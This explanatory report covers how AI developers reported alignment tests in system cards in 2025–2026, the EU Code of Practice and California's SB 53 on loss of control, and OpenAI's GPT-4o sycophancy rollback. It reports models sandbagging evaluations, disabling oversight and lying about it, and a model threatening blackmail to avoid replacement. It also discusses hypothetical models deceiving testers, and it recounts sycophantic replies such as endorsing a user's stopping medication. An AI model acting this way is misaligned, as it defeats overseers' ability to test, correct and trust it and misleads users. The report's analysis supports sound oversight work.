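# How AI developers reported alignment and capability tests in model documentation, 2025–2026

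## Capability results, propensity results and loss of control

A system card is a public document that an AI developer writes and publishes at or near a model's release. It describes how the developer trained the model, which tests it ran, what risks it found and what safeguards it added. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), OpenAI publishes system cards, while Google favors "model cards", a term from a 2019 proposal by Mitchell and colleagues. Meta has also used "system card" for a different sort of document, a library of 22 explainers about systems such as the ranking of Facebook and Instagram feeds.

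Cards for the most capable models vary a good deal in content. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared several from that year. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 covered attacks on the model by outside testers, biological and cyber risk, deception, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy) and the protections around the model. Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 added studies of the model's internal workings and of reward hacking, where a model finds a shortcut that scores well without doing the task. Google's card for Gemini 3 gave more space to training data and architecture. In a wider set of 100 model cards, the study found technical categories in more than 90% and safety-critical categories often in fewer than half.

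In these documents, companies assess their own models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders are right to distrust such self-assessment, and that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. A reader of a system card therefore has to work from the published result, and the kind of result matters a lot.

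### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do at its best. Evaluators might give a model hacking tools and a practice network with known weaknesses, then count how many of those weaknesses it exploits.

A propensity is what a model tends to do in a given situation, whatever else it is able to do. To measure one, evaluators might have a model work as an office assistant in a simulated company, leave an email in its inbox saying that a newer model will replace it next week, and count how often it lies to its managers or obstructs them without being told to misbehave. Toby Shevlane and colleagues distinguished capability evaluations from propensity evaluations in 2023, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws the practical conclusion that proof a system can complete a task is weak evidence of when it will attempt it.

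A propensity also differs from a capability in that a model can have too much of it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) starts from the standard formula for test scores, in which the chance of success is σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the chance of success changes around that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. In this formula, more ability always makes success more likely. For a propensity, the paper multiplies two such curves, σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)), and rescales the result, so that success is likely only when θ, now the model's propensity, lies between a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂. Its example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average ($15, against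 $10 and $5), but a model that is too cautious would choose the first and one that is too reckless would choose the third.

The ideal rate of lying to one's overseers is presumably zero, so the two-sided curve matters less for lying than for caution or agreeableness. Their criticism that most propensity tests reduce behavior to one overall rate applies in both cases. That rate shifts with the mix of situations in the test, and it can fail to distinguish a model that would not do something from one that could not.

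Loss of control, meaning that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, depends on both the model's capabilities and its propensities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists three conditions: the model must have capabilities that could undermine human control, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must deploy it where it has the access and opportunity to do harm. A model that could disable its monitoring but never does so, or one that keeps trying but always fails, is no threat by itself, though a more capable successor to the second could succeed.

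*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 29 tasks to score a model on misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and evasion of monitoring. It multiplies the three scores, so a zero on any one makes the product zero. Across 13 models, the product correlated at 0.84 with how often the models misbehaved undetected in simulated scenarios. The scenarios are not a fully independent test of the score, because the team built them from the same components. When the team compared individual scenarios, the correlation fell to 0.57.

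*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a July 2026 document with more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities, judged that the relevant capabilities were not yet sufficient for a loss of control. It noted, however, that models had already used limited versions of them in certain scenarios, for instance to avoid being replaced. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also found that present evidence for such scenarios is weak, but it attributed this to immature tests and explicitly declined to conclude that the risk is low.

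### Whether a model could deceive its overseers if it tried

Some deception tests measure an ability, although their subject makes them look like propensity tests. Evaluators instruct a model to pursue a hidden goal while being monitored, and record whether it avoids detection. Neither passing nor failing such a test shows whether the model is inclined to lie without instructions.

The ability to deceive matters because of scheming, which is a model covertly pursuing goals that its developer or user did not intend. Scheming requires both a disposition to scheme and enough competence not to get caught, and tests of the ability to deceive address only the competence. For example, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on those models, describes one set of challenges for stealth and another for situational awareness, a model's ability to reason about itself and its surroundings as a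 deployed system. It compares the results with a level that Google had defined, at which Google could no longer detect or rule out a significant risk that the model would undermine human control, even while monitoring its outputs.

### From a test to a conclusion

A capability test leads to a decision in fairly few steps. The developer picks tasks that stand in for a dangerous activity, gets the best performance it can out of the model (by giving it tools or many attempts, or by testing a version trained not to refuse), and compares the model's score with a threshold. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards or holds the release. Even one success is informative, because it shows that the model can do the task.

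The weak point is the assumption of best effort. Evaluators may lack the skill to draw out what the model can do. The model may also be sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability on a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would trigger restrictions on their deployment.

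Drawing a conclusion from a propensity result takes more inference than drawing one from a capability result. The developer picks a behavior, writes scenarios in which the model could show it, runs them many times, has people or another model grade the transcripts, and calculates the share of runs that showed the behavior. Each of these choices affects the reported rate.

Test results depend on the scenario and the prompt. In one set of experiments that the same review describes, models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it, after researchers had given them a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Removing that phrase would change the test. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which presents a set of alignment tests, reports that human raters found its scenarios moderately plausible on average, and attributes this to the inclusion of adversarial probes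 that typical users would not send. Models may misbehave far more often in such scenarios than in ordinary use. However, the *2026 Singapore Consensus* treats the worst behavior found in testing as only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, since testers may have missed a situation that would bring out something worse.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can also make propensity results misleading. If a model behaves well because it recognizes a test, its low rate of misbehavior may not carry over to deployment. Repeating the test does not help, because every run has the same flaw. In 2026 the outside evaluator Apollo Research concluded for this reason that its tests of a Claude 4.6 model could not offer reliable evidence of actual alignment.

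Even if a developer measures a credible rate, say 2% in a realistic scenario, it is unclear what to compare it with. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* lists clear red lines for control-undermining propensities among the things researchers still need to define. The EU Code of Practice asks developers to consider propensities when they identify risks, but CSET (2025), a policy research center at Georgetown University, explains that the tiers for deciding whether a risk is acceptable must rest on capabilities. A company could still commit in advance not to release a model that lies to its overseers in more than a set fraction of runs. Without such a limit, a propensity result can inform a release decision, but there is no set rate at which it would change the decision.

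*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) proposes that, instead of calling a model aligned, developers report how it scored on specified dimensions, with specified software around it and in a specified context of use. Under this proposal, "not measured" is an acceptable entry.

Developers may be able to avoid much of this by testing whether a model is able to deceive. The developer argues that a misaligned model would need certain skills to cause severe harm, shows that the model lacks them, and concludes that its disposition does not matter yet. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by a team from Arcadia Impact, City St George's and SaferAI, examined an argument of this form from Google DeepMind. It praised the argument for avoiding the harder problem of proving alignment, but questioned the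 first step, the claim that severe harm requires stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. It cited the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, and the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a bad software deployment. These cases undercut the premise that ordinary oversight stops severe harm, although both were accidents and so do not show that a scheming model would escape notice.

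The conclusion also holds only while the model lacks the skills being tested, and the developer is working to improve those skills because situational awareness makes a product more useful. Once a model has them, the developer can rely only on propensity evidence and outside safeguards. A model that was already good at hiding its abilities could also fail the test on purpose.

### What 300 clean runs show

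Suppose a developer runs a scenario 300 times and the model never misbehaves. If the true rate of misbehavior is p, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing at least one bad run would have been more than 95%. For n runs, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. For 300 runs, the bound is about 1%.

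A rate of 1% would mean 10,000 cases in a million similar sessions. The clean runs are consistent with any number of cases from zero to about 10,000. Ten times as many runs, all clean, would lower the upper bound to about 1,000 in a million, and lowering it to one in a million would take about three million clean runs.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends using it for samples above 30 and asking how thoroughly investigators looked for the side effect. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same mathematics to AI tests and arrives at 299 clean trials for a 1% rate. She also shows that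 a clean result is weak evidence about rarer harms. If one model misbehaves once in 1,000 prompts and another once in 2,000, a clean run of 520 prompts multiplies the odds that the tested model is the worse one by only 0.77. Making the test more accurate helps far more than adding prompts. If a procedure catches bad models 90% of the time and wrongly flags good ones 10% of the time, a single clean result provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts.

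The 3/n calculation assumes quite a lot:

- The runs are independent. Thirty repeats of each of ten scenarios add up to 300 runs, but if the model's behavior depends mostly on the scenario, they are closer to ten observations.
- The sessions it is extended to resemble the test. Three hundred runs of one scenario put a bound on that scenario only. If the scenario was unusually tempting, the rate in ordinary use may be much lower.
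- The grader catches every bad run. As Kaur stresses, a measured rate belongs to the model, the procedure and the scoring rule together, and a stricter grader can raise it without any change in the model.
- The model behaves the same way whether or not it recognizes a test.

Published results often omit information a reader needs to apply the formula. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) looked at selected zero and near-zero results in developers' documents. In these results, OpenAI counted repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Google counted challenges and treated each as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. A reader cannot simply use any of these counts as n. If a document reports "0%" without the number of runs or the rounding rule, there may still have been some cases.

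### Questions for reading a system card

The *2026 Singapore Consensus* recommends that evaluation reports document the version of the system, the environment, the task, the way testers drew out the behavior, the criteria for success and the assumptions that connect the result to a risk. For propensity results in a system card, this comes down to five questions:

1. Which behaviors did the developer test, and did it test whether the model does them unprompted or only whether it could?
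2. In what scenarios, with what instructions, and did the model show signs of recognizing a test?
3. How many runs were there, and how many of them were independent?
4. What was the numeric result, with its denominator?
5. Could the result have stopped the release, and had the developer written down beforehand what result would do so?

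## What the EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53 ask about loss of control

The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's Senate Bill 53 both require developers of the most capable models to address the danger of loss of control. Neither requires a developer to publish how often its model lied to testers or resisted correction. Under the Code, a developer would normally have to report such a result to a regulator in confidence. Under SB 53, disclosure outside the company depends largely on the developer's own safety framework. This is a published set of rules for which severe risks the developer assesses and what it does when a model reaches a risk threshold.

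### Which developers the rules cover

The Code is a guide to complying with the EU AI Act, which is binding law. The Act puts extra duties on companies that offer "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. According to guidelines from the European Commission (2025), the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

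Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on July 10, 2025, turned these duties into detailed commitments in a chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and the European Commission lets a company withdraw its signature at any time, but the duties under the Act apply either way. A company that does not sign has to show by other means that it complies. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI among the signatories, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers loss of control.

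The duties began on August 2, 2025 for new models, and companies have until August 2, 2027 to bring older models into line. For the first year, the European Commission promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. It could not enforce the duties or impose fines until August 2, 2026. The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for its own tests and order corrective measures (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). In serious cases it can ask a company to withdraw a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, so formal action may be rare at first.

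The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is itself a binding law. The governor signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Only the state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. By comparison, the EU's 3% fine would be €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover.

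### Loss of control in the Code

A company that signs the Code must analyze four "specified systemic risks", whatever other risks it finds:

- The model helps someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or contributes to an accident of that kind.
- People lose control of the model.
- The model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- The model enables harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

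Appendix 1.4 defines loss of control as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible causes it lists include abilities, such as self-replication and self-improvement, and dispositions, such as power-seeking and resistance to having one's goals changed. It also lists deception, which could be either.

Appendix 1.3 separates these more carefully. It lists fourteen capabilities that can be sources of risk, including evading human oversight and knowing when an evaluation is under way. A test of whether a model could deceive its overseers if it tried would fall under these. The appendix also lists ten propensities:

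1. misalignment with what people intend
2. misalignment with human values, such as disregard for fundamental rights
3. a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, for example to manipulate or deceive
4. a tendency to make things up, spread misinformation or obscure where information came from
5. discriminatory bias
6. unreliable performance
7. "lawlessness", meaning action without reasonable regard for legal duties or for other people's legal interests
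8. goal-pursuing, harmful resistance to changes in its goals, or power-seeking
9. collusion with other AI systems
10. poor coordination or conflict with other AI systems

Developers measured bias and unreliability as product problems long before the Code existed. The first, third, eighth and ninth entries on the list come closest to what alignment assessments test for. A signatory must consider the listed propensities when identifying the risks its model poses, but the Code doesn't require a particular test or set a pass mark for any of them.

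The glossary's broad definition of deception covers behaviors that "systematically produce false beliefs in others", including behavior that serves a goal by evading oversight. Its example is a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms. Sandbagging therefore counts as deception, which is one of the listed causes of loss of control. A developer that finds its model sandbagging on a biology test has evidence relevant to loss of control, as well as an unreliable biology score. Appendix 3.2 separately requires signatories to use techniques that minimize this kind of deception during tests.

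### How much testing of propensities the Code requires

Measure 3.2 requires state-of-the-art evaluations of a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Affordances include the tools and computing power available to the model. Read literally, the "and/or" would let a developer test only capabilities and skip propensities.

That reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the text. One of the Code's opening recitals directs signatories to interpret every measure in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. Measure 7.1 also requires the developer to give the AI Office at least a high-level description of the model's propensities, which would be difficult to write without ever having tested them. So a signatory probably has to examine propensities for loss of control, but it has a lot of freedom to choose which ones to examine and how.

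The standards for whatever tests a developer does run are fairly demanding. They include open-ended testing for unexpected behavior and a search for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe. Samwald and colleagues give large enough samples, repeated tests with different prompts and environments, and close reading of transcripts as examples of rigor. These practices would help with several of the problems that make a propensity rate hard to interpret.

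Capabilities take priority over propensities in the decision to release a model. Under Measure 4.1, a signatory must define measurable risk tiers for each of the four specified risks, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The tiers must be based on capabilities and "may additionally incorporate" propensities. For example, a developer might define its next tier for loss of control as the ability to hide a long plan from a competent monitor. Two models that lack this ability would both fall below the tier, even if one lies to its overseers whenever it gets the chance and the other never does.

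Besides applying the tiers, the developer must consider everything it learned in its risk analysis, leave a safety margin in case its tests missed some of the model's abilities, and hold the model back if it judges the risk unacceptable. A bad propensity result could therefore stop a release, but only if it led the developer to judge the overall risk unacceptable.

### What the AI Office receives and what the public receives

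The signatory gives its evidence to the AI Office in a Model Report, the risk document the Code requires for each covered model. Measure 7.3 calls for all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with an account of how the signatory ran the tests, scored them and elicited the behavior. For each relevant evaluation, the signatory must attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, and supply a larger random sample if the Office asks. It must also include any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk.

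Measure 7.7 requires a developer to give the Office this report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those required by national security law. A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version containing its reasons for going ahead. It must update the report when the model's propensities change materially enough to undermine those reasons. It must also send the Office an update on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. EU confidentiality rules protect what the Office receives.

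The public is entitled to much less. Measure 10.2 requires developers to publish a summarized version of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, but the developer may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken a safeguard. The Code does not explain when publication is necessary, so the developer presumably decides first. A lawful public summary might answer none of the questions a careful reader would ask about a propensity result, although the full Model Report should answer nearly all of them.

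The Code has a separate reporting process for serious incidents. A signatory has two days to report its model's involvement in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harms to health, rights, property or the environment. The five-day category includes a model copying its own weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) out of secure storage, but no category specifically covers a model lying to an overseer.

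### Loss of control in SB 53

SB 53 is organized around "catastrophic risk", which it defines by the size of the harm and the kind of conduct that causes it. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will materially contribute to that harm by doing one of three things:

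- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

The third item covers loss of control more narrowly than the EU definition does, because evading control counts only where it could plausibly lead to harm on that scale. A lie to a tester does not itself cause 50 casualties, so it matters under this definition only as evidence of a larger danger. The developer is the first to decide whether to treat it that way.

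Section 22757.12 requires each large developer to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The section does not mention propensities. Its closest requirement is that the developer describe how it manages risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer could address even that requirement with tests of what its models can do.

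A large developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, and a system card can serve as one. The report must summarize the catastrophic risk assessments the developer made under its own framework, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer therefore has to summarize its alignment tests only if its framework includes them as part of how it assesses catastrophic risk. The law does not require it to mention identical tests that it runs as research outside the framework.

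SB 53 gives developers some reason to promise less in their frameworks, because a developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million. Each test it adds is one more thing it must disclose and can be fined for not carrying out. Developers also have a reason to include more, since the framework is public and anyone can see if it omits propensities. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

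### California's confidential channels

Developers report some of the evidence most relevant to loss of control only to the state of California. Under SB 53, large developers must send the California Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Internal use matters because a company's engineers may give a model access to code, computing power and unreleased models before its public release.

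Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

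There is a reasonable case for excluding evaluations designed to provoke deception. A duty to report every time testers succeeded would overwhelm the office with test results and might discourage developers from looking for deception. But the exclusion means that SB 53's only explicit provision on deceiving a developer does not cover the kind of evidence that alignment assessments are designed to produce.

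SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff responsible for addressing critical safety risks who tell the Attorney General or a federal authority that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such concerns. Employees' reports to the state are also exempt from the public records law.

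### What the legislature took out

An earlier version of SB 53 would have made more of this public. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the bill as of July 2025, when several of its provisions on loss of control were stronger than in the final law.

| Subject | Bill in July 2025 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Developer publishes them on its website | Developer sends confidential summaries to the state |
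| Testing for evasion of control | Developer describes its test procedures "in specific detail" | Developer describes its approach to capability thresholds |
| Assessments at release | Developer publishes the results of any risk assessment under its protocol | Developer publishes summaries |
| Deception as an incident | Any deception that subverts controls, outside tests designed to elicit it | Same, but only with materially increased catastrophic risk |
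| Loss of control as an incident | Death, injury or financial damage | Death or bodily injury |

In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says internal-use assessments were removed from public disclosure to address opponents' concerns. The same round of changes dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. While these changes weakened the bill, another strengthened it by lowering the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries in the July version to more than 50 in the final one.

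The committee relied partly on propensity evidence to explain why loss of control deserves attention. It cited a test in the Claude 4 system card in which the model learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair, and indicated that it would blackmail him. The committee noted that this happened in a research setting and that experts disagree about how large the risk is. The law it was analyzing would not clearly have required Anthropic to publish that result.

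### A model that deceives its tester in 5% of runs

Suppose a developer writes a test to see whether its new model will lie. The model works as an agent in a simulated company, and in 50 of 1,000 runs it gives the tester a false account of what it has done. The developer has signed the Code, counts as a large frontier developer under SB 53, and is about to release the model in the EU and California.

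Under the Code, a developer whose model lies in 5% of runs must assess what that means for loss of control. The developer might argue that a model that is honest in 95% of runs does not "systematically" produce false beliefs. That argument seems weak, because the model may lie quite predictably in certain situations, and the Code's list of propensities also includes a tendency to deceive. The developer must then estimate the risk, although the estimate can be as loose as "moderate". If its risk tiers depend on capabilities alone, the lying does not move the model into a higher tier. The developer can still release the model if it can justify the remaining risk, for example by showing that its monitoring catches nearly all of the lies.

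The AI Office should receive the 5% lie rate in the Model Report, along with the scenario, the scoring method and at least five random transcripts. The chance that none of the five contains a lie is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The Office would need 59 random transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one lie. Without the duty to include transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk, the Office could easily receive the rate and five transcripts with no lies.

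The public might receive only a statement that the developer assessed loss of control and found the risk acceptable with its safeguards in place. That would arguably be a high-level description of the result, and Measure 10.2 does not clearly entitle the public to the figure.

Under SB 53, the developer's duties regarding this test depend on its framework. If the framework includes the test in its assessment of catastrophic risk, the developer had to run it and must publish a summary of the assessment and its results. The law does not specify how detailed the summary must be, so the developer could leave out the rate. If the framework covers only capabilities, the developer had no duty to run the test or publish its results, but it would be taking a legal risk if it claimed that the model had shown no sign of deception.

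The 50 lies are not a critical safety incident under SB 53, because they happened in an evaluation designed to elicit them. The developer would have to report them to the Office of Emergency Services only if it used the test to assess catastrophic risk from internal use, and then only in summary. Otherwise, SB 53 would not require the developer to tell the state government about the 5% rate.

The result changes if the model deceives the developer in some other setting. For example, a model might deliberately fail a hacking test to hide that it can disable industrial control systems. The developer designed that test to elicit hacking, so the exception for deception tests arguably does not apply. If the model was subverting the developer's monitoring and the hidden ability materially increased catastrophic risk, SB 53 would give the developer 15 days to report it. Under the Code, the developer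 could no longer rely on the hacking score to place the model in a risk tier and would need to test it again with better methods.

If the model instead disabled a monitor during real engineering work at the company and lied about it, the developer would have to report this in California, subject to the same condition about catastrophic risk. In the EU, no incident deadline would apply unless the model also caused one of the listed harms or copied its weights out of storage. The event might count as a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. If it undermined the developer's case for releasing the model, the developer would have to update the Model Report and give the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. The California report would stay confidential as well, although from January 2027 the Office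 of Emergency Services must publish anonymized, aggregated information about such incidents each year.

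## The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback and OpenAI's later reporting of sycophancy

In April 2025, before the Code or SB 53 applied, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it because the model had become too sycophantic. The update had passed the company's pre-launch review. OpenAI then described that review in some detail, so outsiders can see how it weighed evidence about a behavioral tendency before a launch and compare its promises with what it published later.

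The update changed GPT-4o, a model OpenAI had added to ChatGPT a year earlier. According to OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), the rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night they edited the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28 they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

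Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former government technologists, collects examples that users posted. ChatGPT praised a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick", endorsed one user's decision to stop taking medication, and insisted to another that they were a divine messenger. These examples do not show how common such replies were, but OpenAI acknowledged that the model had been validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions, as well as flattering people.

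### How a new reward signal may have tipped the balance

OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals cover, among other things, whether a reply is correct, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, and it includes an instruction not to be sycophantic.

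The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this signal could reward flattery. The update also included changes meant to improve memory and bring in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

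A made-up example shows how changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings and similar signals have a combined weight of w and the primary signal has a weight of 1 − w, the honest reply scores 0.8 − 0.3w overall and the flattering one scores 0.6 + 0.3w. The flattering reply scores higher once w is above one third. Starting from w = 0, two changes that each add 0.2 would both pass if tested separately, because the honest reply still scores higher at 0.2. Together they raise w to 0.4, and the model learns to flatter.

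OpenAI has not published its real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The post-mortem contains no experiment in which the company checked that explanation by retraining the model without the ratings signal. Still, the explanation is plausible. Georgetown Law cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which models trained to predict human preferences often favored well-written sycophantic replies over more accurate ones. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The role of memory is less clear. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

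### Which results could stop the launch

OpenAI ran several kinds of checks before releasing an update. Automated "offline" tests measured skills such as math and coding, along with personality and general usefulness. Staff who knew the Model Spec well talked to the model, which the company informally called "vibe checks". Safety tests checked whether the model met a required standard. Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version.

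The safety tests could block a launch, but OpenAI described them as "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". They also covered high-stakes conversations on subjects such as suicide and health. For potential frontier models, the company checked for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and those results could block a launch too. OpenAI also tested for the model's own tendencies, such as hallucination (stating false things as fact) and deception, but used most of these tests more to track progress than to block a launch.

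OpenAI's deployment process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but none of that work had become part of the launch review. Georgetown Law points out that public datasets for testing sycophancy already existed. They might not have caught this problem, since a test of whether a model repeats a user's factual errors can miss a model that praises bad decisions.

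The vibe checks came closest to catching the sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, although they worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The offline tests looked good and the A/B test users liked the model, so OpenAI launched it. The company later called this decision "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison agreed. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025), a blog post named after OpenAI's, he says the biggest miss was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers.

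The A/B test was also a poor check for sycophancy because it measured users' approval, which the new reward signal had trained the model to win. A more flattering model would tend to do well on both the test and the reward signal. Apart from the testers' unease, all the evidence depended on user approval or on a test that did not measure sycophancy. But OpenAI has not published how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine, so it is hard to know how much weight their reaction deserved at the time.

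### What OpenAI promised

In the post-mortem, OpenAI committed to changes that bear directly on how it reviews and reports propensities:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the deployment process.
- It would announce even subtle updates to the models in ChatGPT and explain their known limitations.

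OpenAI also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before launch. It made the commitment on announcements because it had not proactively announced the April update, which it had expected to be subtle. It had also described safety testing in system cards only for big launches.

### The sycophancy scores in the GPT-5 card

About three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) included a section on sycophancy. In an offline test, the company gave each model a fixed set of messages that resembled real ChatGPT traffic and could provoke a bad reply, then scored the replies for sycophancy. Lower scores are better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, gpt-5-main (the fast model that replaced it) 0.052, and the slower reasoning model gpt-5-thinking 0.040.

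OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of replies from early A/B tests with real users. In preliminary figures, sycophancy was 69% less common in gpt-5-main's replies than in GPT-4o's for free users, and 75% less common for paying users. These reductions are close to the 64% drop in the offline score, which is some evidence that the improvement extended beyond the test messages.

The card omits the number of messages and the margin of error, and it does not explain the scale. A score of 0.145 could mean that about one reply in seven was sycophantic, or it could be an average of how sycophantic the replies were. The percentages from real traffic are relative, so they do not show how common sycophancy was before or after. The comparison is with the most recent GPT-4o, and the card has no score for the version withdrawn in April, so readers cannot tell whether the new test would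 have caught the failure that led to the test.

OpenAI also assigned sycophancy scores to replies during training and used them as a reward signal. This is a reasonable way to make a model less sycophantic, but the model may learn to avoid only the flattery that the scorer recognizes. If the published tests, including the sample from real traffic, used the same scorer, subtler flattery would go undetected in both training and testing. It is unclear from the card whether OpenAI used the same scorer. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, predicts that targeting the specific misbehavior will not work in the long term, but counts a shift from obnoxious to subtle sycophancy as a large improvement in the short term.

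### Emotional reliance in the later cards

After GPT-5, OpenAI's published results moved toward emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. The GPT-5.1 addendum has no sycophancy score. The tables of contents in the cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 Instant, GPT-5.6 and the August 2026 ChatGPT models list no section on sycophancy. The safety, health and alignment sections of the GPT-6 Astra card also have no sycophancy score.

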